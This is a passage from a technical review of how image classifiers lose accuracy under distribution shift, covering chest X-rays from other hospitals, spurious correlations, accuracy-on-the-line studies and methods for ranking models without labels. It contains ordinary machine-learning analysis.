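If α = β = 2 and n = 10, the pool's share is 4/14, so about 29% of the "matched" set would be no better than unfiltered images. The share shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

They then measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

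If the correction is right, ImageNet-V2 is weaker evidence of fragility than it first appeared, and held-out accuracy carries over to a properly matched new collection to within about four points. But an experienced team trying to reproduce a distribution still missed it by enough to lower accuracy by 12 points, and nobody could have predicted that drop from the held-out score. Images that people find harder to recognise may also show the relevant features less clearly, a change that Hu and colleagues' scheme excludes.

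### X-rays from other hospitals

Moving a medical model to another hospital is a more ordinary kind of shift. In the pneumonia study mentioned earlier, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured AUC on held-out patients from the training hospitals and on patients from other hospitals.

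| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

All five external scores are lower, but only three of the differences are statistically significant. The two exceptions are the single-hospital models tested in Indiana, where the data included just 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a real drop.

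The combined model's internal AUC of 0.931 is the highest of the internal scores and the most misleading. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. They also trained a network to recognise the hospital from an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. When they scored the combined pneumonia model on each hospital's patients separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the single-hospital models. The 0.931 was a correct measurement on the pooled patients, but much of it reflected the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, which doesn't help a doctor who works in one of them.

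They checked this explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as it did internally. A roughly tenfold difference in rates raised the internal score but not the score in Indiana. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the hospital is an irrelevant feature whose association with the label changes. The experiment shows this effect in real X-rays at plausible rates of disease.

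Recent studies of chest X-rays report both large and small drops. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 detection model with an AUC of 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset, collected over a longer period at the same institution. Performance can therefore drop even within one institution. *An Adaptive Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports on five selected models with internal AUCs above 0.84. A combination of the best three scored 0.650 on one outside dataset and 0.659 on another.

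In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) took models trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on data from the NIH and Stanford. External AUCs were only 0.009 to 0.027 below internal ones, for example 0.783 compared with 0.793.

Labelling may explain part of this contrast. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used the same set of labels for all the hospitals, whereas the labelling protocols in the *Adaptive Deep Learning Framework* study differed between datasets. In that study, the combined model's AUC for fluid around the lungs was 0.48 on one of the outside datasets, slightly worse than chance. Because this finding is so common, we suspect that the meaning of the labels changed as well as the images. An external test can overstate a model's failure if the outside hospital defines the disease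 differently.

### Extreme test sets and ordinary use

The model's accuracy of 28% when the hair colours of men and women are swapped shows how far its accuracy can fall and that it relies heavily on hair colour. It does not predict the model's accuracy in use, because no real population has this swap. Hu and colleagues say that an OOD test can reflect real performance "to some extent", but they have no data from deployed models, so their experiments cannot show to what extent.

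An extreme result becomes more useful once the developer can estimate how often the unusual cases will occur. Suppose that a share q of future faces come from the reversed combinations of gender and hair colour, and the rest from the combinations seen in training. If the faces within each group resemble those in the test sets, the networks' average accuracy will be

(1 − q) × 99.13% + q × 28.34%.

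Average accuracy is 95.6% when the reversed groups make up 5% of people (q = 5%), 92.1% at q = 10%, and 63.7% at q = 50%. A developer who expects few exceptions may decide that the average is acceptable, but the model would still be wrong about seven times in ten for people in the reversed groups, however small q is.

After a shift, a held-out score still sets a minimum for overall accuracy if some inputs come from the training distribution. If 90% of them do, a model with 99.13% held-out accuracy will score at least 0.9 × 99.13%, or 89.2%, even if it gets everything else wrong. This minimum falls with the share of familiar inputs and reaches zero when there are none. The held-out score is still useful then as a baseline, since 67.65% under the joint shift counts as a large loss only because the same networks scored 96.96% on held-out images.

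### Predicting the drop without labels

A developer often has plenty of inputs from the new setting but no labels for them. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from these unlabelled inputs. One of the simplest is average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the network's confidence, meaning the probability that it assigns to its chosen answer:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled held-out data. Suppose it is 95%.
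2. Find the threshold that 95% of its confidence values on those data exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. Run the network on the unlabelled new data and count how often its confidence exceeds 0.7. If this happens for 82% of the inputs, the predicted accuracy is 82%.

ATC assumes that the network becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes. Another method, usually called Agreement, needs several models. It measures, without labels, how often pairs of them give the same answer on held-out data and on the new data. Agreement and accuracy often change together between the two datasets, so the change in agreement can predict the change in accuracy.

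Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table gives some of their results.

| Test data | Main change | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
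|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New data collection | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 0.932 | 9 |
| Camelyon17 | Different hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 0.219 | 0.473 | 1 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst group | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

The methods work well on corrupted images, which earlier studies had used most. They fail on the last three datasets, where all the test images come from a group that contradicts a correlation in the training data. On Waterbirds, one method had a correlation of −0.960, so it ranked the models in nearly reverse order.

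Yu and colleagues suggest that ATC fails because the networks are overconfident. The CelebA networks learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. ATC counts these confident mistakes as correct. Agreement can fail in a similar way, because models that have learned the same correlation will make the same mistakes.

Each of these groups contains only one label, which could also make some of the methods less accurate. To check this, Yu and colleagues took single categories of PACS, where there is no strong spurious correlation, and tested five methods that don't need a variety of labels. The average rank correlation for each category was between 0.637 and 0.786. This supports their view that spurious correlations cause much of the failure, although PACS also differs from the other datasets in other ways. The CelebA results are also noisy because they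 come from 30 models and 180 test images.

Even the good results are less reassuring for a developer with a single model, because a method could rank the models perfectly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

These methods are therefore least dependable under the conditional shifts that do the most damage in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Labelling a small random sample of the new data is safer when possible. With 100 labelled images, the standard error is at most five percentage points, small enough to easily distinguish an accuracy of 28% from one of 99%.

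## Whether held-out accuracy picks the better model

Even when held-out accuracy is a poor estimate of every model's accuracy after a shift, the model with the highest held-out accuracy may still be the best one. Ranking hundreds of models by held-out accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy after the shift on some datasets, and the reverse order on others.

### Accuracy on the line

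Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on standard test images. The points for the 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training and no special robustness technique fell close to a line. The r², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. The second video set had categories that matched ImageNet's less well.

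ResNet-50 loses about 50 points of accuracy on ObjectNet, so held-out accuracy predicts accuracy there very poorly, but it still ranks the models well.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and found the pattern on many pairs of datasets. One of their main training sets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The table gives some of their results.

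| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection of similar images | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another source, same categories | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | New camera locations, pre-trained models | 0.881 | 66 |
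| iWildCam | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a network's size, training length or amount of training data moved it along the same line. In most of these cases, a developer who improved held-out accuracy in these ways also improved accuracy after the shift.

The points fit a straight line best after a probit transform of both accuracies. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so it turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where improvements are hard to come by. Going from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.03 on the new scale, and going from 98% to 99% is a step of 0.27. The line is then

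OOD accuracy = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + offset).

With a slope of 0.7 and an offset of 0, models with held-out accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% would score 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% after the shift, all lower but in the same order. The transform also preserves order, so it affects the forecast of a model's accuracy but not which model ranks first.

A high R² is less reassuring when a developer's candidate models have similar accuracies, because it measures the fit over the whole range of models, including very poor ones. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, every model with ordinary training lies within one percentage point of the line. Even if they are right, when two models' predicted accuracies are less than two points apart, the model with the lower prediction can be the more accurate one under the shift. In the example above,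 held-out accuracies of 95% and 96% give predictions only about 1.5 points apart.

Models can also leave the line because they learned from different data. Taori and colleagues call a model's height above the line its effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the standard and shifted accuracies and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. On the image collections they tested, the main high-accuracy models above the line had seen far more training data than ImageNet contains. One network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. More data did not always help, though, and another network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

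Effective robustness alone is a poor criterion for choosing a model. A model that scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones may be further above the line than a model that scores 90% and 76%, but the second model is right more often on both. Taori and colleagues found cases of this among networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. When scored on the worst of several neighbouring frames in a set of videos, these networks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50 networks on the same test.

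#### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. It has two equally common labels, y = −1 and y = 1. The inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution centred on yμ, where μ is a fixed vector, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

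Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + (β/γσ) cos(θ, Δ).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, and the second is a model's deviation from it. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. The cosine is therefore typically around 1/√d in d dimensions, and the deviations disappear as d grows.

This argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can be far from linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A conditional shift that reverses a spurious correlation is more like the adversary's choice than the random one. It moves the inputs along the feature the networks use and against their weights, so the networks that rely most on the feature should lose the most accuracy.

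#### The exceptions that Miller and colleagues reported

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a tumour-detection task in which the OOD tissue images come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with a held-out accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, reduced but did not eliminate it.

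Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 also gave weak correlations. When Miller and colleagues added the same amount of independent random noise to every pixel, R² was 0.44. They suspected a mismatch between the patterns in the noise and those in the images, because their model predicts a line only if the spread of the data changes by the same factor in every direction. When they instead added noise with the same covariance as the images, so that its pixels varied together as real pixels do, R² rose to 0.93. A third exception was a version of iWildCam with a different split between training and test images.

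They therefore advise that, if the relevant shifts preserve the line, developers can choose the best model under shift by choosing the best one on held-out data. They also observed that a line on one shift often came with lines on similar shifts, so developers can check for a line on a shift similar to the one they expect.

### Recalculating the ranks in Hu and colleagues' experiments

Hu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that held-out accuracy cannot be trusted to compare models. They plotted the held-out and OOD ranks of their six CelebA networks and reported that the two "barely coincide" under the marginal and conditional shifts but almost coincide under the joint shift. They attributed earlier researchers' more favourable results to very small shifts.

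They did not give rank correlations, but their printed accuracies are enough to calculate them. For n models, Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Every correlation in the table is a recalculation of this kind. The last two columns compare the OOD accuracy of the network with the best held-out score with the highest OOD accuracy that any network achieved.

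| Dataset | Shift | Rank correlation | OOD accuracy of held-out winner | Best OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Marginal | 0.66 | 91.32% | 91.32% |
| CelebA | Conditional | −0.03 | 24.15% | 37.52% |
| CelebA | Joint | 0.94 | 71.38% | 71.38% |
| Colored MNIST | Marginal | 0.70 | 41.21% | 49.51% |
| Colored MNIST | Conditional | −0.10 | 0.40% | 0.78% |
| Colored MNIST | Joint | 0.10 | 23.20% | 32.28% |

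The claim holds up best for the conditional shift, where the correlation is about zero on both datasets. It looks too strong for the marginal shift on CelebA, where the network with the highest held-out accuracy was also the best under the shift, and most of the others were within one place of their held-out rank. The explanation based on the size of the shift also fits the faces better than the digits. Hu and colleagues call their joint shift the mildest of the three, but on the digits its correlation is only 0.10, compared with 0.70 for the marginal shift. The explanation doesn't fit ObjectNet either, because the models stayed in mostly the same order there despite a very large drop in accuracy.

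With so few models, most of these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.03 is roughly −0.8 to 0.8, using a standard approximation. Only the correlation of 0.94 is clear evidence of a relationship, since six models in random order would match the held-out order at least this well about once in 120 tries.

The held-out ranks under the conditional shift on CelebA are also fragile. The six accuracies lie between 98.70% and 99.80%, and the three lowest are within 0.05 points of each other. Hu and colleagues use Vgg11 as their main example because it came last on held-out data and second on OOD data. But another training run could easily have changed its held-out rank. It was 0.05 points behind fourth place, a difference of fewer than five photographs even if all 9,600 in the dataset had been held out.

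The choice among these six networks would not have mattered much, because all of them were wrong more often than right on the reversed faces, and a developer who knew this would have rejected them all. The table is therefore weak evidence about rankings in general, though it agrees with the larger studies that found problems when a useful but irrelevant feature changes its meaning.

### When better held-out accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

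The ranking of the two rules for coloured digits reverses once the colours change enough. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for the same reversal in models trained in the ordinary way on real data. They started with Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no clear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift.

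One experiment started with ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds. Each network was frozen except for its last layer, which was retrained from scratch for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data) using ten new seeds, producing 1,000 models in total. Within nearly every group of models that shared a frozen network, those trained longer tended to have slightly higher held-out accuracy but lower accuracy at the new hospital.

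Held-out accuracy varied little among these models, so the trend was hard to see. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at a time, with an added penalty when two of them responded to the same features. Some of the resulting models had lower held-out accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than any ordinary model in their group. On several plots, OOD accuracy first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell, which suggests that past some point the models were learning features peculiar to the training hospitals.

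They then showed how an earlier study could have missed this trade-off. They discarded every ordinary model except those trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten groups together. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with nearly equal held-out accuracy and very different OOD accuracies. The same band had appeared in a large study by Wenzel and colleagues, who reported that they had never observed a trade-off. A study can miss it even when testing many network designs, because different designs can learn similar features.

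Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, to different extents. On Waterbirds and on a collection of arXiv papers from different years, the epoch with the best held-out accuracy was often not the epoch with the best OOD accuracy. This affects early stopping, in which a developer halts training when the validation score stops improving. A developer who uses a validation set from the training distribution may continue training after OOD accuracy has begun to fall.

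Selecting models by held-out accuracy also affects research on robustness. Suppose researchers compare several training methods but keep only the version of each with the best held-out score. If high out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy requires some loss of held-out accuracy, they will discard the models with the highest OOD accuracy before testing them, and their results will seem to confirm that there is no trade-off. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on more than one distribution during development.

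Their experiments show that such trade-offs occur in real data but, as they acknowledge, not how often. The clearest trends came from last layers trained on frozen features, with a penalty that few developers would use. They have not applied that penalty to whole networks because doing so would take too much computing. They also propose, informally, that inverse correlations become more likely as a shift grows. But results on ObjectNet suggest that the size of the accuracy drop is a poor guide to whether they occur, and that it matters more whether the features that help on held-out data become misleading.

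### Noisy labels and nuisance features

Memorising wrong labels can also produce an inverse correlation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that interpolate noisy data, meaning they fit every training label, including the incorrect ones. The relevant features point to the correct label, so a network can fit an incorrect one only by using whatever else distinguishes that example, such as irrelevant details of the image. Sanyal and colleagues call these details nuisance features.

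They first trained small networks on a version of the two-label Colored MNIST with different rates of label noise, until the networks made no training errors. The OOD digits had clean labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. Networks with higher held-out accuracy also did better on the OOD digits when the noise rate was low, but worse when it was high.

They then trained more than 400 models on FMoW satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. The outcome depended on both the noise and how completely the models had fitted it:

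| Labels | Training accuracy | Held-out and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | Positively correlated |
| Noisy | 100% | Inversely correlated |
| Noisy | Below 100% | Positively correlated, but less closely than with clean labels |

The models in the last row were smaller, had stronger penalties on their weights or had their training stopped early. Spurious correlation alone was therefore not enough to reverse the ranking on this dataset, and Sanyal and colleagues report evidence that noise alone was not enough either. However, they applied the label noise with a probability of 0.5, and few developers would knowingly train on labels that noisy.

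#### The conditions of the theorem

Sanyal and colleagues prove a result for linear classifiers that shows how nuisance features can do so much damage. The classifier has weights ŵ and predicts the sign of ŵ·x. The relevant features are enough to determine the label, and the shift adds a random vector δ that changes only the nuisance features. The components of δ are independent, with average values νᵢ and a spread governed by σ. Let k be the number of nuisance features to which the classifier gives any weight. The theorem needs three conditions:

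- The weight on each of these k features has a size of at least τ and at most M.
- On average the shift pushes against the weights: −Σ ŵᵢνᵢ / Σ |ŵᵢ| is at least γ, where γ is positive and the sums cover the k features.
- The classifier's margins are small: whenever ŵ·x is positive, it is at most τγk.

Let C be the largest positive value of ŵ·x. For every input that the classifier originally labels positive, the probability that the shift changes its prediction is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

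Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Suppose every nuisance weight has size 0.1, so τ = M = 0.1, and γ = 1, σ = 1 and C = 5. With 60 nuisance features, Γ is 0.83 and the shift changes the prediction with probability at least 56%. With 80 features, Γ is 5.6 and the probability is at least 99.6%. Each feature has a small influence, but the shift pushes them all in a harmful direction and the effects add up.

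The theorem concerns the errors of one classifier. For held-out accuracy to rank classifiers in the opposite order from OOD accuracy, those with better held-out accuracy must also rely more on nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues found this in a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and incorrect labels on 20% of the training examples. As they added training data, held-out accuracy rose, but so did the number and size of the nuisance weights, and OOD accuracy fell. When all the labels were correct, more data improved both accuracies.

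The second condition is the most restrictive. Sanyal and colleagues argue that even a slight misalignment between the shift and the classifier is enough for their result. In their simulation, however, the ranking reversed when the shift was within 45 degrees of the direction opposite the weights, and the correlation became more positive as the angle approached 90. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is close to 90 degrees from any fixed one, and in that case Miller and colleagues predict a linear relationship. The two theories are compatible, and in both the effect on the ranking depends on the direction of the shift. Random changes in the nuisance features should leave the ranking mostly intact, while changes that oppose what the classifiers learned can reverse it.

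### Reversed rankings inside a positive average

A line on a whole OOD test set can hide images on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for them. It needs no information about the images' backgrounds or other features:

1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the same data and measure each one's held-out accuracy.
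2. Run every model on every OOD image and record whether it is right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Decide how many images, S, to select, and give each image a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Calculate each model's weighted OOD accuracy, then the correlation between these accuracies and the held-out ones, after a probit transform of both.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent, in small steps that lower the correlation plus the penalty λ(S − Σsⱼ)². Here sⱼ is the weight of image j, and the penalty keeps the total weight close to S.
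6. Select the images whose weights end up near 1 and calculate the correlation again on models that had no part in choosing them.

Even 100 images have about 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to try. The continuous weights make the search feasible, but they don't guarantee that it finds the lowest possible correlation.

In the chest X-ray task, models had to distinguish images with any abnormal finding from images with none. They were trained on four collections, and the OOD images came from a fifth. The correlation between held-out and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 OOD images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, the threshold Salaudeen and colleagues use for a reversal.

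| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest reversed subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
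| PACS (objects in several styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

The correlation can be negative on 77% of the X-rays and still be strongly positive on the whole set. For example, if one model is a point worse than another on the 77% and ten points better on the rest, it is 0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 1 = 1.5 points better overall. A correlation measures the direction of a trend and how closely the models follow it, but not how many points separate the models. The −0.60 could therefore mean that the models with better overall accuracy lose many points on the 77%, or only a few.

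#### Does the search find a subset whatever the data?

With so many possible subsets, a search for a negative correlation might succeed on any dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues report several checks for this. They selected the images with one set of models and measured the final correlation with another, so the result can't be due to accidents in the models that guided the search. They also repeated the X-ray experiment using different families of network for the two steps, such as ResNets for one and vision transformers for the other. The negative correlation was weaker but persisted.

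Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set, as expected. This rules out only the possibility that a smaller sample reverses the trend by itself. The images that models most often misclassified gave a more useful comparison. Their correlation was near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. PACS is probably the best evidence that the search can fail, because even with 2,804 models, the search found a reversal in only 6% of the images.

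These controls make it unlikely that the large subsets are artefacts of the search, but they leave the cause uncertain. The final test used new models on the same images, so it does not show that new X-rays would divide in the same way. Incorrect labels could also contribute, because a more accurate model is more likely to disagree with an incorrect label, and the test counts each such disagreement as an error. The check on the most misclassified images makes it less plausible that incorrect labels explain the whole effect, but they could still explain part of it. Running the search on held-out images from the training distribution would help identify the cause, since a large reversed subset there could not result from a shift.

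Salaudeen and colleagues found that the selected X-rays differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in some findings. One category of abnormality around the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The share with no finding was almost unchanged, at 39% and 38%, so the search did not work by picking mostly one label. These differences are too small to identify the feature at fault. The subsets also depend on how the models learned, and vision-language models not trained on these tasks did not show the reversal.

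An overall ranking may be wrong for some kinds of input. The model with the highest average OOD accuracy is still the right choice if only the average matters. If the model must also work for a particular group of patients, a developer needs a separate ranking for that group.

### Ranking models by the shape of their representations

Held-out data can provide measurements other than accuracy. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) examined the numbers that a network calculates just before its final classification. These numbers place each image at a point in a high-dimensional space, where the images of one class form a cloud. Two properties of these clouds proved useful. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating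 the classes. Effective utility is between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than necessary.

Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many different settings, all reaching between 88% and 95% test accuracy. To measure how well the networks' features transferred, they froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features to recognise the categories of another dataset. Networks with higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 did better on the new categories, while CIFAR-10 test accuracy predicted performance only weakly and inconsistently. They suggest that strongly compressed clouds indicate features too specialised for the original task.

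They then tried the measures on downloadable ImageNet networks. Each of 20 designs came in an older and a newer version, and the newer one always had higher ImageNet accuracy. The two geometric measures correctly predicted which version would transfer better to each of nine datasets in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%.

The two percentages seem to cover different sets of comparisons. The 126 comparisons cover nine datasets for each of the 14 designs in the published table of predictions, whereas 37.22% corresponds to 67 out of 180, or all 20 designs. Counting from the table, ImageNet accuracy was right in 40 of the same 126 comparisons, or 32%, so the geometric measures have a larger lead when both are scored on the same set. But the measures selected the older version for 13 of the 14 designs, and always selecting the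 older version would have been right 85 times, or 67%. The measures were right only seven more times than this simple rule. For the two largest vision transformers, they were right on only one and four of the nine datasets.

These results apply to transfer to new categories. Chou and colleagues also tested networks on corrupted images with the original labels, which is closer to the shifts that Hu and colleagues study. Held-out accuracy was the best predictor on those images, although it did not always work. Chou and colleagues did not test whether geometry can rank models when an irrelevant feature's association with the label changes. For now, geometry is not a general replacement for a labelled OOD test.

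### When to use a held-out ranking

A developer can reasonably choose by held-out accuracy when all of the following are true:

- Labelled data from a similar shift have already shown that the ranking holds for models like the candidates.
- The candidates had the same training data and the same pre-training, if any.
- The gap between the candidates is larger than the usual scatter around the line, which may mean a gap of two points or more in predicted OOD accuracy.
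- Nobody has reason to think that a feature which predicts the label in training will predict it differently in use.

The last condition excludes many medical models that will move between hospitals, and any model known to rely on a background that may change. Heavy label noise is another warning sign if the models have fitted all their training labels. When checking a past shift, the developer should include models from different stages of training and some with mediocre held-out scores, because a falling trend can be hard to see among models with nearly identical high scores.

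Without labels from a similar shift, agreement between the candidate models gives a rough check on whether held-out accuracy picks the better one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when OOD agreement between pairs of models is linearly related to their held-out agreement, OOD accuracy is also linearly related to held-out accuracy. This check is least trustworthy when all the models rely on the same spurious feature, since they will then agree on the same mistakes.

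When any of the conditions fails, it is again safer to choose using a small random sample of labelled new data, and every candidate should classify the same images. Suppose that on 10% of the new images, one of two models is right and the other is wrong. With 500 labelled images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about √(0.10 / 500), or 1.4 percentage points, so a true gap of four points would usually be detectable. If the gap is too small for the sample to detect, the developer can label more images or choose on other grounds, such as cost.

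## Why networks rely on irrelevant features

Networks lose accuracy when hair colour or digit colour changes because their predictions depend on that colour. Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependence by whether the irrelevant feature predicts the label in the training data. Let z be one value of the feature, such as grey hair.

- A network has learned a marginal spurious correlation if it uses z to tell labels apart even though P(yᵢ | z) = P(yⱼ | z) for every pair of labels.
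- A network has learned a conditional spurious correlation if it uses z to tell labels apart and P(yᵢ | z) ≠ P(yⱼ | z) for at least one pair.

They illustrate both with gender classification. In their example of a marginal spurious correlation, a network trained only on black-haired faces becomes less confident about grey-haired ones. A network trained on faces where each gender had its own hair colour predicts the opposite gender when the test faces swap the colours.

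The definition of the marginal kind works only when the labels are balanced. If 80% of the animals in a dataset are cats and the background is uninformative, then P(cat | grass) is 0.8 and P(dog | grass) is 0.2, so the definitions would count any use of the background as conditional. Comparing P(y | z) with P(y) avoids the problem, because the two are equal whenever z is uninformative. When the labels are balanced, as they are for the faces, both versions give the same result.

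### What the best classifier for the training data would do

The ideal classifier for the training distribution shows when reliance on an irrelevant feature is a mistake. Take a label that is 0 or 1, and assume again that R and Z are independent once the label is known. Bayes' rule gives

P(1 | r, z) / P(0 | r, z) = [P(r | 1) P(z | 1) P(1)] / [P(r | 0) P(z | 0) P(0)].

Since P(z | y) P(y) equals P(y | z) P(z), the logarithm of these odds splits into one term for each feature:

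log-odds = log [P(r | 1) / P(r | 0)] + log [P(1 | z) / P(0 | z)].

The ideal classifier answers 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. In the two-label digits, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so its term is ±ln 3, or ±1.10. Colour agrees 90% of the time, so its term is ±ln 9, or ±2.20. The answer therefore always follows colour, and shape affects only the confidence, which is 96% when shape and colour agree and 75% when they disagree.

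More training data from the same distribution would only bring a network closer to this classifier. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider families of distributions that differ only in how an irrelevant feature relates to the label. They show that a model that is ideal for one member of the family can do worse on another than a model that ignores its input.

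Log loss is −ln of the probability a model assigns to the correct label, so lower is better. The ideal classifier for the training digits, for example, averages a log loss of 0.28 on them. If colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test, the classifier's loss rises to 1.70, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that always assigns 50% to each label.

#### When the ideal classifier would ignore the feature

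The same formula leads to a different conclusion when the relevant feature determines the label. If a shape never occurs with label 0, P(r | 0) is zero and the first term is infinite, so no finite colour term can change the answer.

| Relevant feature | Irrelevant feature in training | Ideal use of the irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves doubt about the label | Predicts the label | Uses it |
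| Determines the label | Usually predicts the label | Ignores it |
| Determines the label | Always predicts the label | Either feature is enough |
| Either of the above | Uninformative | Ignores it |

Conditional reliance is therefore optimal on the original Colored MNIST, where the labels are noisy, but not for telling cows from camels when their shapes are clearly visible, even if most of the cows stand on grass. When hair colour always matches gender, the training data do not determine which feature a network should use. An uninformative feature contributes a constant, log [P(1) / P(0)], which is zero when the labels are balanced, so marginal reliance again looks like a failure of learning.

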